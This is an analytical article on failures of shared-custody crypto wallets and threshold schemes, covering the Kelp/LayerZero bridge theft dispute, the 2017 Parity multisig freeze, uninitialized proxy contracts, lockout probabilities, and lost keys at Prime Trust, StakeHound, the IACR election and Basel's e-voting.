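LayerZero and Kelp have blamed each other since the day after the theft. On 19 April, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called the loss "a direct consequence" of Kelp's single-verifier setup and said Kelp had chosen that setup despite advice to use several verifiers. Kelp answered the next day that the setup was LayerZero's documented default. According to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*, Kelp also said that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 without LayerZero specifically recommending a change.

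In early May Kelp published a longer rebuttal. According to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed*, Kelp said the setup had come up in eight meetings over about two and a half years. It also produced screenshots of messages in which an alleged LayerZero employee approved the setup. Kelp cited public data showing that about 47% of 2,665 active contracts on LayerZero had the same one-verifier minimum, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*.

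On 8 May LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communication and conceded it had "made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. In its full report ten days later, LayerZero claimed for the first time that Kelp's bridge had once required two verifiers and that Kelp had reduced the number to one. Kelp again replied that LayerZero had approved the setup, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded*.

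Most of these claims can be true together. Kelp could have gone from two verifiers to one with a LayerZero employee's approval, following LayerZero's examples but not its general advice. LayerZero's report does not date the change, but outsiders should be able to, because the settings are on a public blockchain. The 47% figure shows that Kelp's choice was common, but it counts contracts rather than the money behind them, so it is weak evidence of whether other large bridges took the same risk.

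Kelp was responsible for running a bridge with no second verifier to contradict a false confirmation, and LayerZero was responsible for the systems that produced the false confirmation. LayerZero could also have refused to sign for a bridge set up this way. Its verifier now checks each application's settings before signing and rejects applications that rely on it alone. LayerZero's account gives no reason why it could not have done this earlier.

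After the theft, Kelp moved its bridge to Chainlink, a competitor of LayerZero. LayerZero gave 5,000 ether and lent another 5,000 to an industry rescue that raised over $300 million, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). The Arbitrum network froze part of the stolen funds.

### A quorum of information

Shared custody needs independent sources of information as well as multiple keys. Its protection against deception depends on the smallest number of sources an attacker must falsify to obtain enough genuine approvals. At Bybit that number was one, because all the signers relied on Safe's website and could not readily interpret what their devices showed. Adding signers who relied on the same website would not have raised it. At Drift the number was one or two, depending on whether the same false request deceived both members.

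Kelp's verifier had more data sources, but the attacker knocked some of them offline with a flood of traffic, and the verifier then lowered the number that had to agree. Taking a key holder offline doesn't help a thief in this way, because the contract still requires m signatures. If the verifier had always required agreement from at least one outside source, the flood of traffic would have stopped the bridge instead of letting the attacker empty it.

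The tradeoff between theft and lockout applies to data sources as well as keys. Suppose a verifier uses two sources of its own and one outside source. If all three must agree, an attacker has to corrupt all of them to steal funds but can halt the bridge by taking any one offline. If only two must agree, the bridge keeps working when one source goes offline, but the Kelp attacker, who had corrupted two servers with one stolen login, would have succeeded without taking any source offline. Two servers that share an administrator should count as one source, just as two keys with one owner count as one point of control.

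Thieves used false information again in September 2026, when they broke into a backend wallet system at the exchange Bitget, falsified transaction data and stole $351.6 million, according to The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026). *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a higher total. An initial review found no stolen private keys, according to EconoTimes' *Bitget Says Initial Investigation Found No Private-Key Compromise* (2026).

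### Which remedies would have worked

The table gives the likely effect of each remedy if it had been the only change.

| Remedy | Bybit | Drift | Kelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent display | Would probably have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | No effect, since software signed |
| Separate data sources | No effect | No effect | Would have stopped it, if the verifier refused to sign without them |
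| Waiting period | Would probably have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it, if someone was watching | Might have stopped it |
| Expiring approvals | No effect | Would have made it harder | No effect |

An independent display is a separate program, ideally from another supplier and on another machine, that works out what a transaction will do and describes it in words. At Bybit, it would have had to show in words that the transaction replaced the wallet's rules, because the raw fields were too easy to misread. At Drift, a display that showed the change of administrator would have needed to alert only one of the two members. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that can only make transfers, so that signers are never given an unreadable transaction.

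LayerZero has adopted a version of this for its own multisig. Each signer downloads the transactions and uses their own machine to compute the code they sign, so a compromised central server cannot slip in another transaction. Each also runs a checking program and keeps its criteria secret from the company and the other signers. An attacker therefore can't easily test a forged transaction against all the checks beforehand.

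Blockaid's *$285M Gone* proposes an automated co-signer that simulates every transaction and withholds its signature if the result breaks a set policy. Blockaid sells such a product and calls it immune to social engineering. Giving the co-signer a key is sensible, because the Bybit thieves submitted the signed transaction themselves and would have bypassed a checker that could only refuse to forward it. But LayerZero's verifier couldn't be socially engineered either, and it signed a forgery because its data was false. A compulsory co-signer can also block every transaction if it breaks down. Blockaid proposes an override for such failures, which attackers could also target.

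Waiting periods give people time to discover that they have been deceived. Drift's old delay would have started only when the approvals reached the blockchain, so the attacker could not have waited it out in secret. The members would have had at least a day to notice a public proposal to replace the administrator. At Bybit, a delay could have applied only to changes in the wallet's rules, leaving ordinary transfers unaffected. The false web page would not have bypassed the delay, because the contract acts on the real transaction. Anyone who looked up the wallet elsewhere could have seen the pending change.

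Kelp reacted within 46 minutes, so a one-hour delay on large withdrawals might have given it time to intervene, if a pending withdrawal had alarmed its staff as much as a completed one. LayerZero also had evidence of the problem, because its monitoring tools were receiving true answers while its verifier received false ones. It is now building a system to compare the two.

Drift could have let its council pause the exchange immediately but made it wait to appoint an administrator. Waiting periods can slow councils such as Drift's, which exist to act quickly in an emergency, and Blockaid thinks this is why Drift chose a low threshold and no delay. But an emergency usually calls for stopping something, and a thief who captures the power to pause can cause disruption but cannot take the money. Kelp's multisig could pause the contracts at once, which saved about $100 million.

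Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* lists a third required signature among the controls that would each have changed the outcome. That seems optimistic, because the attackers had spent six months getting to know Drift's contributors and needed only three days to recover after most of the council was replaced. A third signature would have delayed them, but they might well have obtained it.

Expiry would have helped only at Drift, since the other two attackers used their approvals almost at once. A one-minute limit would have forced the Drift attacker to submit the first approval promptly, leaving a proposal to change the administrator in public view while they tried to deceive the second member. The attacker would not have had to deceive both members in the same minute, because once an approval reaches the blockchain, the multisig stores it until enough others arrive. People who sign offline need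 longer than a minute, but a one-day limit would suit most of them, and it would have voided any approval the attacker already held on 30 March.

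## The Parity freeze of 2017

On 6 November 2017, a user deleted a program that 587 multisig wallets on Ethereum needed in order to make payments. This froze the 513,774.16 ether they held, which the owners could no longer move even with valid approvals. Nobody stole the ether or the owners' keys. The wallets came from Parity Technologies, a British company whose software many start-ups used to hold money they had raised from the public. A thief had robbed three Parity wallets in July, and the replacement code that Parity published the day after the theft made the freeze possible.

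### One library for every wallet

The fee for storing a program on Ethereum rises with the program's length, so Parity split its wallet in two. Each customer got a short contract that held the money, the list of owners and the number of approvals required. All the wallets shared one copy of a much longer contract, the library, which contained the rules for spending. Qureshi explains that programmers on Ethereum share code in this way to save on fees.

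Slightly simplified, these lines connected each wallet to the library:

```
function() payable {
    if (msg.value > 0) Deposit(msg.sender, msg.value);    // ether has arrived: record it
    else if (msg.data.length > 0) _walletLibrary.delegatecall(msg.data);    // pass on any other request
}
```

This function runs when somebody sends the wallet a request that matches none of its few other functions. If ether comes with the request, the wallet records a deposit. Otherwise it passes the request to the library with the delegatecall command, which runs the library's code on the wallet's own data and money. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes ready-made code for contracts, compares the effect to having the library's code inside the wallet.

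Suppose a wallet has three owners and requires two approvals, and the owners want to pay a supplier 100 ether. One owner sends the wallet a request called "execute" with the supplier's address and the amount. The wallet has no function of that name, so it passes the request to the library. The library's code checks that the sender is listed as an owner in the wallet's data, then checks the amount against a daily limit that any owner may spend alone. The payment is over the limit, so the code records it as pending with one approval. A second owner then sends a request called "confirm". The code now counts the required two approvals and sends 100 ether from the wallet to the supplier.

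The wallet itself contributed only data and money to this process. The library did all the checking, counting and paying.

### The theft of July 2017

The library also contained a set-up function, initWallet, which each new wallet called once to record its owners, approval threshold and daily limit. But wallets forwarded every request they did not recognise to the library, no matter who sent it, and the library did not check whether a wallet already had owners. A stranger could therefore run initWallet again on somebody else's wallet and replace its owners.

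On 19 July 2017 a thief took control of three wallets that held the proceeds of token sales. According to Palladino (2017), who analysed the theft for OpenZeppelin, emptying each wallet took two transactions. The first replaced all the owners with the thief's address and reduced the required approvals to one. The second was an ordinary "execute" request, which the library approved because it came from the wallet's only owner. The thief took 153,037 ether, worth about $30 million. One of the three victims, æternity, put its loss at around 82,000 ether in *Parity Multisig Wallet Hack* (2017).

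The thief needed none of the owners' keys, so the effective threshold of these wallets was zero. A wallet that required nine approvals out of nine would have been as easy to rob as one that required a single approval.

Nobody could correct the code of wallets already in use, so the only remedy was to move the money out. White-hat hackers recovered another 377,000 ether from vulnerable wallets (cryptonewz, 2017), more than twice what the thief took. They apparently did this by using the same flaw before the thief could.

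### A library that was also a wallet

Parity published a new library on 20 July. These are the lines that mattered in November, again simplified:

```
modifier only_uninitialized { if (m_numOwners > 0) throw; _; }    // stop if there are owners already
function initWallet(...) only_uninitialized { ... }    // record owners and threshold
function kill(address _to) onlymanyowners(...) { suicide(_to); }    // delete this contract
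```

The first line was the fix for the July attack. If someone tried that attack on a working wallet, the library's code would read the number of owners from the wallet's data and stop because it was above zero.

The check did not protect the library itself. A library on Ethereum is a contract with its own address and data, and anyone can send it a request directly instead of going through a wallet. The code then reads the library's data. Nobody had set the library up as a wallet, so its number of owners was zero and the check let the request through. Whoever sent it became the library's owner and could delete the contract with the "kill" function.

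A library doesn't need owners or a function that deletes it. Parity's library had both because its code came from an older wallet, which Parity, the Ethereum Foundation's developers and others had audited. Parity's account of the incident, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017), says that its developers changed as little as possible when they turned this code into a library, to stay close to the audited version. The deletion function had been a reasonable way to retire one wallet, but it became dangerous once hundreds of wallets depended on the contract it could delete. The audit did not cover that use, and Vice reports that the new code had only internal and community review, with no formal audit.

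The library in use until July had a similar set-up function, but according to *Smart Contracts Vulnerabilities*, by Destefanis, Bracciali and colleagues, Parity's developers had already set that library up, so no stranger could claim it. They did not set up the replacement.

### 6 November

The new library had no owner for 109 days. *Parity Wallet Hack 2* (mattcondon, 2017) shows that a user called the library's initWallet function at 14:33 UTC on 6 November and became its only owner. Every wallet kept working after the change of owner, until the user called the "kill" function at 15:25 and Ethereum deleted the library.

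At 15:54 a user named devops199 opened a report titled *anyone can kill your contract* on GitHub, where Parity published its code. The report begins, "I accidentally killed it." The user explained that they had taken ownership of the library because nobody had set it up, and worried that someone might now exploit the wallets that depended on it. Parity issued a warning at 19:51, almost four and a half hours after the deletion. A faster response would not have helped, since the deletion was final and had affected every wallet at once.

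devops199 had also noticed something odd. Asked whether any particular address was an owner, the wallets now answered "true" for every address. The wallet passed this question to the library too, and Ethereum treats a call to an address with no code as a success, even though nothing happens. A withdrawal request would have "succeeded" in the same way, without moving any ether.

### Valid keys and nothing to count them

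After the deletion, each wallet still had its money and its list of owners. The owners still had their keys, and Ethereum still accepted transactions signed with them. But each wallet could only pass requests to an address that no longer contained the program needed to count approvals and send money.

The owners could not switch their wallets to another library, because each wallet's code contained the library's address as a fixed value and no one can edit a contract's code. Parity could not publish a new copy at the old address, because Ethereum calculates a new contract's address from its creator's address and a counter that only increases. Producing the same address from different inputs would have required breaking the network's cryptography.

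The wallets could still receive deposits because the few lines of code that recorded them were in the wallets themselves, as the security alert reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Parity Hack May Impact ETH 500,000 or $146 Million* (2017) shows. Anyone who paid ether into one of the wallets after 6 November added to the frozen funds.

Losing two keys locks the owners of a 2-of-3 wallet out of their funds, but the owners of the Parity wallets were locked out without losing any. All 587 groups of owners, whatever their wallets' thresholds, depended on one contract that anyone could delete.

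### The advice of August

In August 2017 a GitHub user called 3esmit pointed out that the set-up function would be open in the library. The user recommended that Parity call initWallet right after publishing the library, "just to ensure no one will use it", according to Vice.

Parity classed this advice as a "convenience enhancement" and planned to include it in a later regular update. After the freeze, it acknowledged that following the advice or removing the "kill" function would have prevented the loss. Changing the code would have required a new library, which the existing wallets could not have switched to. But Parity could have protected them all by manually sending one transaction to the library already in use.

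The message described how to take over the library but not what an owner could then do, which may be why Parity took it as a suggestion for publishing code more tidily. A developer who checked what an owner could do would have found the "kill" function a few lines further down. The warning, the code and the library's lack of an owner were also public for about three months. In that time, any of the wallets' owners could have moved their money or even set up the library themselves, though a stranger who did that would have gained the power to freeze everyone else's funds.

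### Who was locked out

The largest victim was the Web3 Foundation, which supports the blockchain project Polkadot. OpenZeppelin estimated that the foundation had over 300,000 ether in a frozen wallet, at least 58% of all the ether frozen. CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze* puts the value of the foundation's frozen ether at $98 million. Polkadot had raised more than $145 million the month before, according to cryptonewz. The foundation said that work would continue because it had other funds. Polkadot's founder, Gavin Wood, had also founded Parity, which wrote the wallet.

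Golem, another project funded by a token sale, lost access to very little. Its chief executive, Zawistowski, explained in *Parity / Multisig / Ethereum* that Golem kept its main funds in a multisig by a different developer, in use since November 2016, and only a small fraction in a Parity wallet. The two wallets did not share a library, so the deletion could freeze only the Parity wallet.

Fortune (2017) reported early estimates of the total ranging from $150 million to $280 million. Parity's later figure was 513,774.16 ether, excluding other tokens in the wallets. This ether was worth about $156 million at the $304 price quoted in the press that week, so the higher estimate was well off.

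The owners had little prospect of compensation. The law firm Proskauer (2017) noted that Parity gave its software away under a licence that disclaimed all liability. A customer might still have sued for negligence, but would have had to show that the maker of free software owed its users a duty of care. Even if the customer won, Parity might not have had enough money to pay. Recovering the ether would take a change to Ethereum's records, and the funds were still frozen in March 2019, according to Fortune (2019).

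### Accident or attack

Cappasity, a company with 3,264 ether in a frozen wallet, disputed that the deletion was an accident. According to The Register's *Parity's $280m Ethereum wallet freeze was no accident* (2017), Cappasity's founder, Kosta Popov, called it "deliberate and fraudulent" and suggested going to the police.

Cappasity based this on a list of requests from one user, published in *Accidental Ethereum Wallet Freeze Was Actually Deliberate* (Shaikh, 2017). On 5 November, the user called functions for changing an owner and deleting a contract. On 6 November, at 16:01 and 16:02 UTC, the user sent "execute" requests to Polkadot's wallet and then to Cappasity's.

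The two "execute" requests are weak evidence of a planned attack. They came more than half an hour after the deletion and about seven minutes after devops199 reported it on GitHub. By then every address counted as an owner, so the user may have been testing whether strangers could now spend the money. An attempt to take it would have looked the same, but a thief would have had little reason to report the flaw first. The requests of 5 November are stronger evidence against an innocent mistake, because they suggest the user was already trying to take over and delete contracts. Shaikh does not say which contracts those requests went to.

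Some of the evidence that devops199 was a beginner is also weak. Naked Security quoted a tweet in which devops199 seemed to admit to being one ("eth newbie"), but a reader pointed out that the Twitter account described itself as a parody.

The user clearly meant to call the "kill" function, but may not have known that hundreds of wallets depended on the contract. Theft is an unlikely motive, because owning the library gave the user no control over any wallet's money, and deleting it made that money inaccessible to everyone. mattcondon thinks the user was experimenting with the exploit from July and does not blame them. That seems too generous towards somebody who deleted a stranger's contract on a live financial network, even if they did not foresee the result.

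### Ethereum restricts deletion

The command that deleted the library, SELFDESTRUCT (originally called SUICIDE), erased a contract's code and sent its ether to a chosen address. An Ethereum upgrade on 13 March 2024 restricted the command, as rya-sge (2024) describes in *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you*. It still sends the ether, but it erases the code only if the same transaction created the contract. If somebody took over a library like Parity's today and called "kill", the library would stay in place and the wallets would keep working.

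Ethereum Magicians' *EIP-6780*, a discussion among developers, gives a planned reorganisation of Ethereum's data storage, not Parity, as the reason for the change. The reorganisation would scatter each contract's data, making it hard to find and erase. Dedaub's *EIP-4758 and EIP-6780*, an impact study that the Ethereum Foundation commissioned, concluded that the restriction would affect only a few known projects. It found that over 98% of the cases in which known contracts deleted and re-created a contract would work as before.

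One developer in the discussion objected that the restriction would itself freeze money. The developer's project used unchangeable contracts that relied on deleting and re-creating other contracts in separate transactions. Under the new rule, most of their functions would fail, leaving users' funds "locked indefinitely". The post did not identify the contracts, so the claim is hard to assess, but the reasoning is sound because a change to the network's rules can break a contract even if its code stays the same.

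*EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes to limit the self-destruct command further by ending the last cases in which it can destroy ether along with a contract. A replay of Ethereum's history found only two such cases since the 2024 upgrade.

### The same omission, again and again

Developers continued to publish shared contracts without setting them up. Many later contracts follow a pattern like Parity's, in which a short contract called a proxy holds the data and money and passes requests to another called the implementation. The main difference is that the proxy keeps the implementation's address in its data, where an authorised person can change it. This appears to solve the problem of the Parity freeze, and Destefanis and colleagues recommended it.

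In 2017 OpenZeppelin had promoted its upgrade system as something that could have rescued Parity's wallets. In September 2021 it learned that one of its widely used designs could freeze in the same way. The design put the upgrade function in the implementation rather than the proxy, so that each project could decide who may approve upgrades. That function could also run code from the new version, so that a project could adjust its data during the switch. A stranger who set up an ownerless implementation could become its upgrade administrator and use this feature to run code that deleted the implementation, along with the function needed to replace it.

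OpenZeppelin's *UUPSUpgradeable Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes how its team found more than 150 ownerless implementations on five networks and set them up before announcing the flaw. The team named a dummy contract as the owner so not even OpenZeppelin could control them. 3esmit had advised Parity to do essentially the same thing. As far as OpenZeppelin knows, no project lost money.

Other teams had narrow escapes:

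| When | Contract | How it came to have no owner | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | Wormhole, a bridge with $736 million in the contract | An earlier repair had undone the set-up | A researcher reported it, and Wormhole fixed it the same day |
| January 2023 | Biconomy's shared wallet contract | Nobody was certain to set it up | Reviewers found that a deletion would freeze every wallet using it |

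PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted* describes the Wormhole case, for which the researcher received the bridge's maximum reward. Code4rena (2023) describes the Biconomy case. In both the Wormhole and Parity cases, the danger came from a fix for an earlier flaw.

Since 2024, attackers on Ethereum have been unable to freeze money by deleting such a contract, but they can still take over a proxy that nobody has set up. Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack* reports that in July 2025 researchers found attackers had been watching for new proxies and setting them up moments before their owners did. The attackers inserted a hidden contract that passed users' requests to the genuine code, so everything seemed normal. Security Alliance's *The CPIMP Backdoor* (2026) says these contracts reached dozens of projects and often lay dormant for months. Rekt's *USPD* reports that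 the attacker of USPD, a dollar-token project, made the public site Etherscan display the audited contract.

In May 2026 Aurellion Labs, a finance project on Arbitrum, lost about $456,000. According to Verichains' *Aurellion Labs Hack Analysis* (2026), its owner had added a new component and forgotten to call the set-up function, so an attacker called it. Ronin made a similar mistake in August 2024, when a faulty upgrade skipped a set-up function and left the bridge requiring no approvals.

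The mistake persists partly because auditors usually examine code. Nethermind's *CPIMP Attack* points out that the code in these cases can be correct, because the failure is in how the team publishes it. Automated tests can also miss the mistake. Destefanis and colleagues doubted that common methods would have caught Parity's flaw, since these check individual steps of a program and the freeze required two steps in a particular order. A simple safeguard, which OpenZeppelin now recommends, is to have the contract set itself up as it is created, so that it always has an owner.

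### Code that nobody can repair

The obvious lesson from Parity is to use less code and never let anyone change it. Immunefi's *Harvest Finance Uninitialized Proxies Bugfix Review* gives the case for unchangeable code, which is that a contract that lends out your tokens cannot later become one that takes them. The later incidents support this, because most of them involved mechanisms that existed only to let someone replace the code.

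A simpler design would have prevented the freeze. If Parity had put the full code in each wallet, every wallet would have had owners from its creation, and there would have been no shared contract to delete. Customers would have paid more to create a wallet, but the extra fee would have been trivial compared with the 875 ether that the average frozen wallet held. Parity could also have kept the shared library but used a feature of Ethereum's main programming language that prevents libraries from storing data, so the library could not have had an owner.

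But Parity's wallets were unchangeable too, and that is why the freeze lasted. The table compares four designs.

| Wallet design | If someone deletes the library | If someone finds a flaw | Who can change the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the code in each wallet | There is no library to delete | Owners must move their money out | Nobody |
| Shared library at a fixed address (Parity) | Every wallet freezes | Owners must move their money out | Nobody |
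| Shared library that each wallet's owners can replace | Owners choose another | Owners choose another | Enough of the owners |
| Shared library that the developer can replace | The developer chooses another | The developer repairs every wallet | The developer |

If a wallet's code can't be changed, the only response to a flaw is to move the money out while the wallet can still send it. White hats did this in July, when the flaw let too many people withdraw. The same response was impossible in November because nobody could withdraw funds.

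Bybit's loss in 2025 shows the risk of the third design, since the thieves got the signers to approve replacing the contract that held the wallet's rules. They could not have done that to a wallet with a fixed address for that contract, though they might still have tricked the signers into approving an ordinary payment. The fourth design gives control over every wallet to the developer, or to anyone who obtains the developer's key, so the effective threshold is one. OWASP's *SC10:2026 Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026), an entry in a list of the ten main risks to smart contracts, covers stolen upgrade powers and forgotten set-up steps.

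Putting unchangeable code in each wallet is probably the better choice when wallets only have to count approvals and make payments. The code can be short enough to check thoroughly, and owners can move to a new wallet when they want different features. A bridge is harder to leave unchangeable because it has to keep up with changes in the networks it connects.

A wallet could also include a few lines of its own code, independent of any library, that let a larger majority of its owners choose a new library after a week's delay. The delay would leave time to notice a fraudulent change. With this code, owners of the frozen Parity wallets would have been locked out for only that week. The code might not be needed for years but would have to work when it was, so owners would be wise to test it by switching to an identical copy of the library while the old one still works.

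## Lost keys, missing shares and absent holders

The owners of the frozen Parity wallets still had every key. Owners can also lose access while the software works, because too many key holders cannot or will not sign. The blocking number, the smallest number of missing keys that prevents a transfer, is five under a 5-of-9 rule but only two under an 8-of-9 rule.

### Lost, absent, unwilling or sabotaged

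A key can become unavailable because its holder loses it, is absent when the others need it, or refuses to use it, or because somebody sabotages it. How the lockout ends depends on the cause.

An absent holder usually comes back, so the funds are only delayed, although at Multichain one man's arrest locked out his whole team. A holder who refuses to sign may change their mind, perhaps in return for payment. Unlike absence, loss or sabotage, refusal is something designers may want to allow, because it lets a minority veto a decision. A lost key never comes back, so losses add up over the years unless somebody replaces the keys. Sabotage is often easier than theft because a saboteur can ruin a key without reading it.

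Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a key is lost or its holder is refusing to sign. A holder who wants to block a payment without taking the blame can claim to have lost the key, and nobody can prove otherwise.

### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose each of nine holders independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable. Under a 9-of-9 rule, all nine must be available, which happens 63% of the time (0.95 to the ninth power), so the chance of lockout is 37%. An 8-of-9 rule also works when exactly one holder is missing, which happens another 30% of the time, so the chance of lockout falls to 7%. The last column of the table assumes that a thief has a separate 5% chance of getting each key.

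| Rule | Blocking number | Chance of lockout | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.003% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6-of-9 | 4 | 0.06% | 1 in 870,000 |
| 7-of-9 | 3 | 0.8% | 1 in 39 million |
| 8-of-9 | 2 | 7% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 9-of-9 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 512 billion |

The lockout figures for high thresholds are more believable than the theft figures, because an extra signature may do nothing against a thief who exploits a weakness the keys share, whereas one ordinary mishap is enough to cause a lockout under 9-of-9, and two are enough under 8-of-9. Beyond about seven of nine, each additional required signature probably adds little protection against theft and makes lockout much more likely.

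Ronin quickly raised its threshold from five to eight after the theft, which reduced the number of missing or withheld keys that would block a withdrawal from five to two. Sky Mavis had four keys, so it alone could now stop every withdrawal, either deliberately or through a server failure.

The table overstates how much reliability Ronin gave up, because Sky Mavis's four keys were likely to fail together. If those keys are treated as one unit, and that unit and the other five validators each have an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance of lockout was already 1.1% under the old rule and rose to 7.1% under the new one. The chance of theft, ignoring the forgotten allowlist entry, fell from 1 in 88 to about 1 in 670,000. The bridge was already closed for repairs, so a lockout would have caused little disruption.

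Ronin found a better balance when its bridge reopened with 11 validators and a higher threshold for large withdrawals only. Two missing validators could delay withdrawals of $1 million or more, but it took four to delay smaller ones.

### Prime Trust's steel plates

Prime Trust, a Nevada-regulated custodian that held over $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency and cash at its peak, lost access to a wallet it thought it had retired. *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc* (US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware) gives the most detailed chronology, relying largely on the company's own disclosure statement.

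Prime Trust created the wallet in March 2018. In July 2019 it began moving its cryptocurrency to a platform run by the custody software company Fireblocks, and believed it had finished by early 2020. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers the old wallet's deposit addresses, and some of them sent cryptocurrency there. That December a customer asked to withdraw more ether than Prime Trust had in its other wallets. Employees investigated, found that deposits had been going to the old wallet, and discovered they could not open it.

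Opening Prime Trust's wallet took several signatures and a set of physical devices, according to Crypto News Australia's *Prime Trust Filing Reveals Cascade of Failures That Led To Bankruptcy Filing*. The devices were pieces of steel on which the company had etched its recovery phrases, lists of words that software can use to regenerate a key. 404 Media reports that the company lost the devices, and puts the wallet's contents at $38.9 million. Steel protects a phrase from fire and water, but the steel itself can be lost. Requiring several signatures does not help if one company keeps all the devices and loses them.

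The court's account dates the discovery but not the loss, which could have happened at any time after March 2018. A wallet can keep receiving deposits for years without anyone noticing that its keys are missing. Fortune (2023) reports that new managers took over after the move to Fireblocks and before the company gave out the old addresses again, so the people who gave them out may never have seen the steel plates. Withdrawing a few dollars before reusing the addresses would have shown whether anyone could still sign.

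The wallet's contents equaled only about 1% of Prime Trust's peak holdings, but losing them left the company short of the capital Nevada required. A state court put Prime Trust into receivership, and it filed for bankruptcy in August 2023.

### StakeHound and Fireblocks

StakeHound staked its customers' ether, locking it in an Ethereum contract to earn rewards, and gave them a token they could trade in the meantime. In June 2021 it accused Fireblocks of losing 38,178 ether, then worth $74.4 million. StakeHound said the ether "may have been rendered inaccessible" (Fernau, *Stakehound Accuses Fireblocks of Losing $74M of ETH*).

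Only a withdrawal key could release the ether, and using it required three of its four shares, so losing any two would make it unusable. The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys* quotes StakeHound as saying that Fireblocks held two of the shares in encrypted form, left the decryption keys out of its backup, and then lost those keys.

Fireblocks replied that the shares had never been part of its platform or its normal backups. It said that it had given StakeHound one-off advice on splitting and backing up the key, but that StakeHound had never stored a backup with a third party as advised. Fireblocks said it had urged StakeHound to do this "numerous times" (Crawley, 2021). Its chief executive, Shaulov, told Calcalist that StakeHound "did not back up the password and did not confirm it" (*Cryptocurrency security company Fireblocks sued for losing $75 million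 worth of ETH*).

Fireblocks acknowledged that it had received some of the shares, and that its staff could not decrypt a set of shares from the backup during a recovery drill on 29 April 2021. The two companies mainly disagree about who was responsible for keeping a second copy, and the facts on that are unclear. The Block reports that StakeHound had also hired another firm, Coincover, to hold the keys, which is hard to reconcile with Fireblocks' account unless Coincover never received working copies.

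If Fireblocks did hold two shares, one company's mistake was enough to lock the ether, even though locking it took the loss of two shares. Under a 2-of-4 rule, the other two shares would have been enough to recover the ether, but Fireblocks could also have moved it alone. Giving the four shares to four separate organisations would have avoided both problems.

Fireblocks said it was trying to recover the keys through forensics and by searching for weaknesses in the software library that had generated them. The second method could succeed only if the library had produced weak keys, which a thief might also have been able to work out.

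StakeHound's customers carried the risk regardless of who was at fault. Blockworks' *Celsius sues StakeHound to recoup $150M MATIC, ETH and DOT* describes a later lawsuit by one of them, the cryptocurrency lender Celsius. A lost withdrawal key for ether would not explain why StakeHound had failed to return the MATIC and DOT.

### An election that cryptographers could not count

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the field's leading conferences, held an online election for three directors and four officers. Voting closed on 16 November, but the association could not read the result because one of three trustees had lost a private key. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). The trustee resigned, and IACR (2025) lists a rerun from 21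 November to 20 December.

The voting system, Helios, required all three trustees for decryption, so that no two of them could secretly decrypt individual votes. Each trustee generates a private key and publishes the matching public key, and the software multiplies the public keys to make the key that encrypts the ballots. The decryption key is the sum of the three private keys, so losing any one of them prevents decryption.

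Helios had no built-in 2-of-3 option, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), although Bernhard, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure that other developers had added one to their own versions. The all-or-nothing design has the advantage of simplicity. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE* that its key generation fits into a dozen lines of code, which a knowledgeable trustee can check on the spot. A threshold scheme needs several rounds of messages between trustees and far more code, which even an expert may not want to review during the ceremony.

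Benaloh and colleagues also describe two ways to add copies to the simple design. In one, three trustees form a circle and each gives a copy of their key to the next. Every trustee then has two of the three keys, and any two trustees together have all three. In the other, a different pair of trustees holds each key, so three keys require six people. The table assumes that each trustee has a 5% chance of losing everything they hold and a separate 5% chance of a thief copying it.

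| Arrangement | Trustees | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that a thief can read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three keys, no copies | 3 | 14% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Copies passed to the left (in effect 2-of-3) | 3 | 0.7% | 1 in 138 |
| Three pairs | 6 | 0.7% | 1 in 1,080 |

The pairs are about as reliable as the 2-of-3 arrangement and nearly eight times harder to rob, but the association would need six careful trustees instead of three. After the failed election, the association chose a 2-of-3 rule and promised written procedures for trustees. Any two trustees could now collude to read votes, which the old design prevented.

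The IACR lost a month but could rerun its election, whereas the owners of a locked vault cannot start again. Rerunning an election can invite abuse, however. If trustees can see one another's contributions as they arrive, the last to contribute could privately work out the result and, if it was unwelcome, claim to have lost the key. Nothing suggests that this happened at the IACR. A 2-of-3 rule would prevent this tactic, because the other two trustees could finish the count.

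### Basel's three USB sticks

Four months later, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes, most of them from citizens living abroad, in the national referendum of 8 March 2026. The canton had three USB sticks for opening the electronic ballot box. A spokesperson said staff had used the correct code on all three but "none of them worked", according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026).

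Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a security researcher who had spent years looking for flaws in the voting system, argues that the sticks probably held the electoral board members' passwords. The system derives the board's part of the decryption key from those passwords and then wipes them, so no copy would have remained on the computer. The researcher does not believe three secure sticks could fail at once by chance. Many such sticks erase themselves after several wrong PINs, and the researcher guesses that somebody with physical access entered wrong PINs on purpose.

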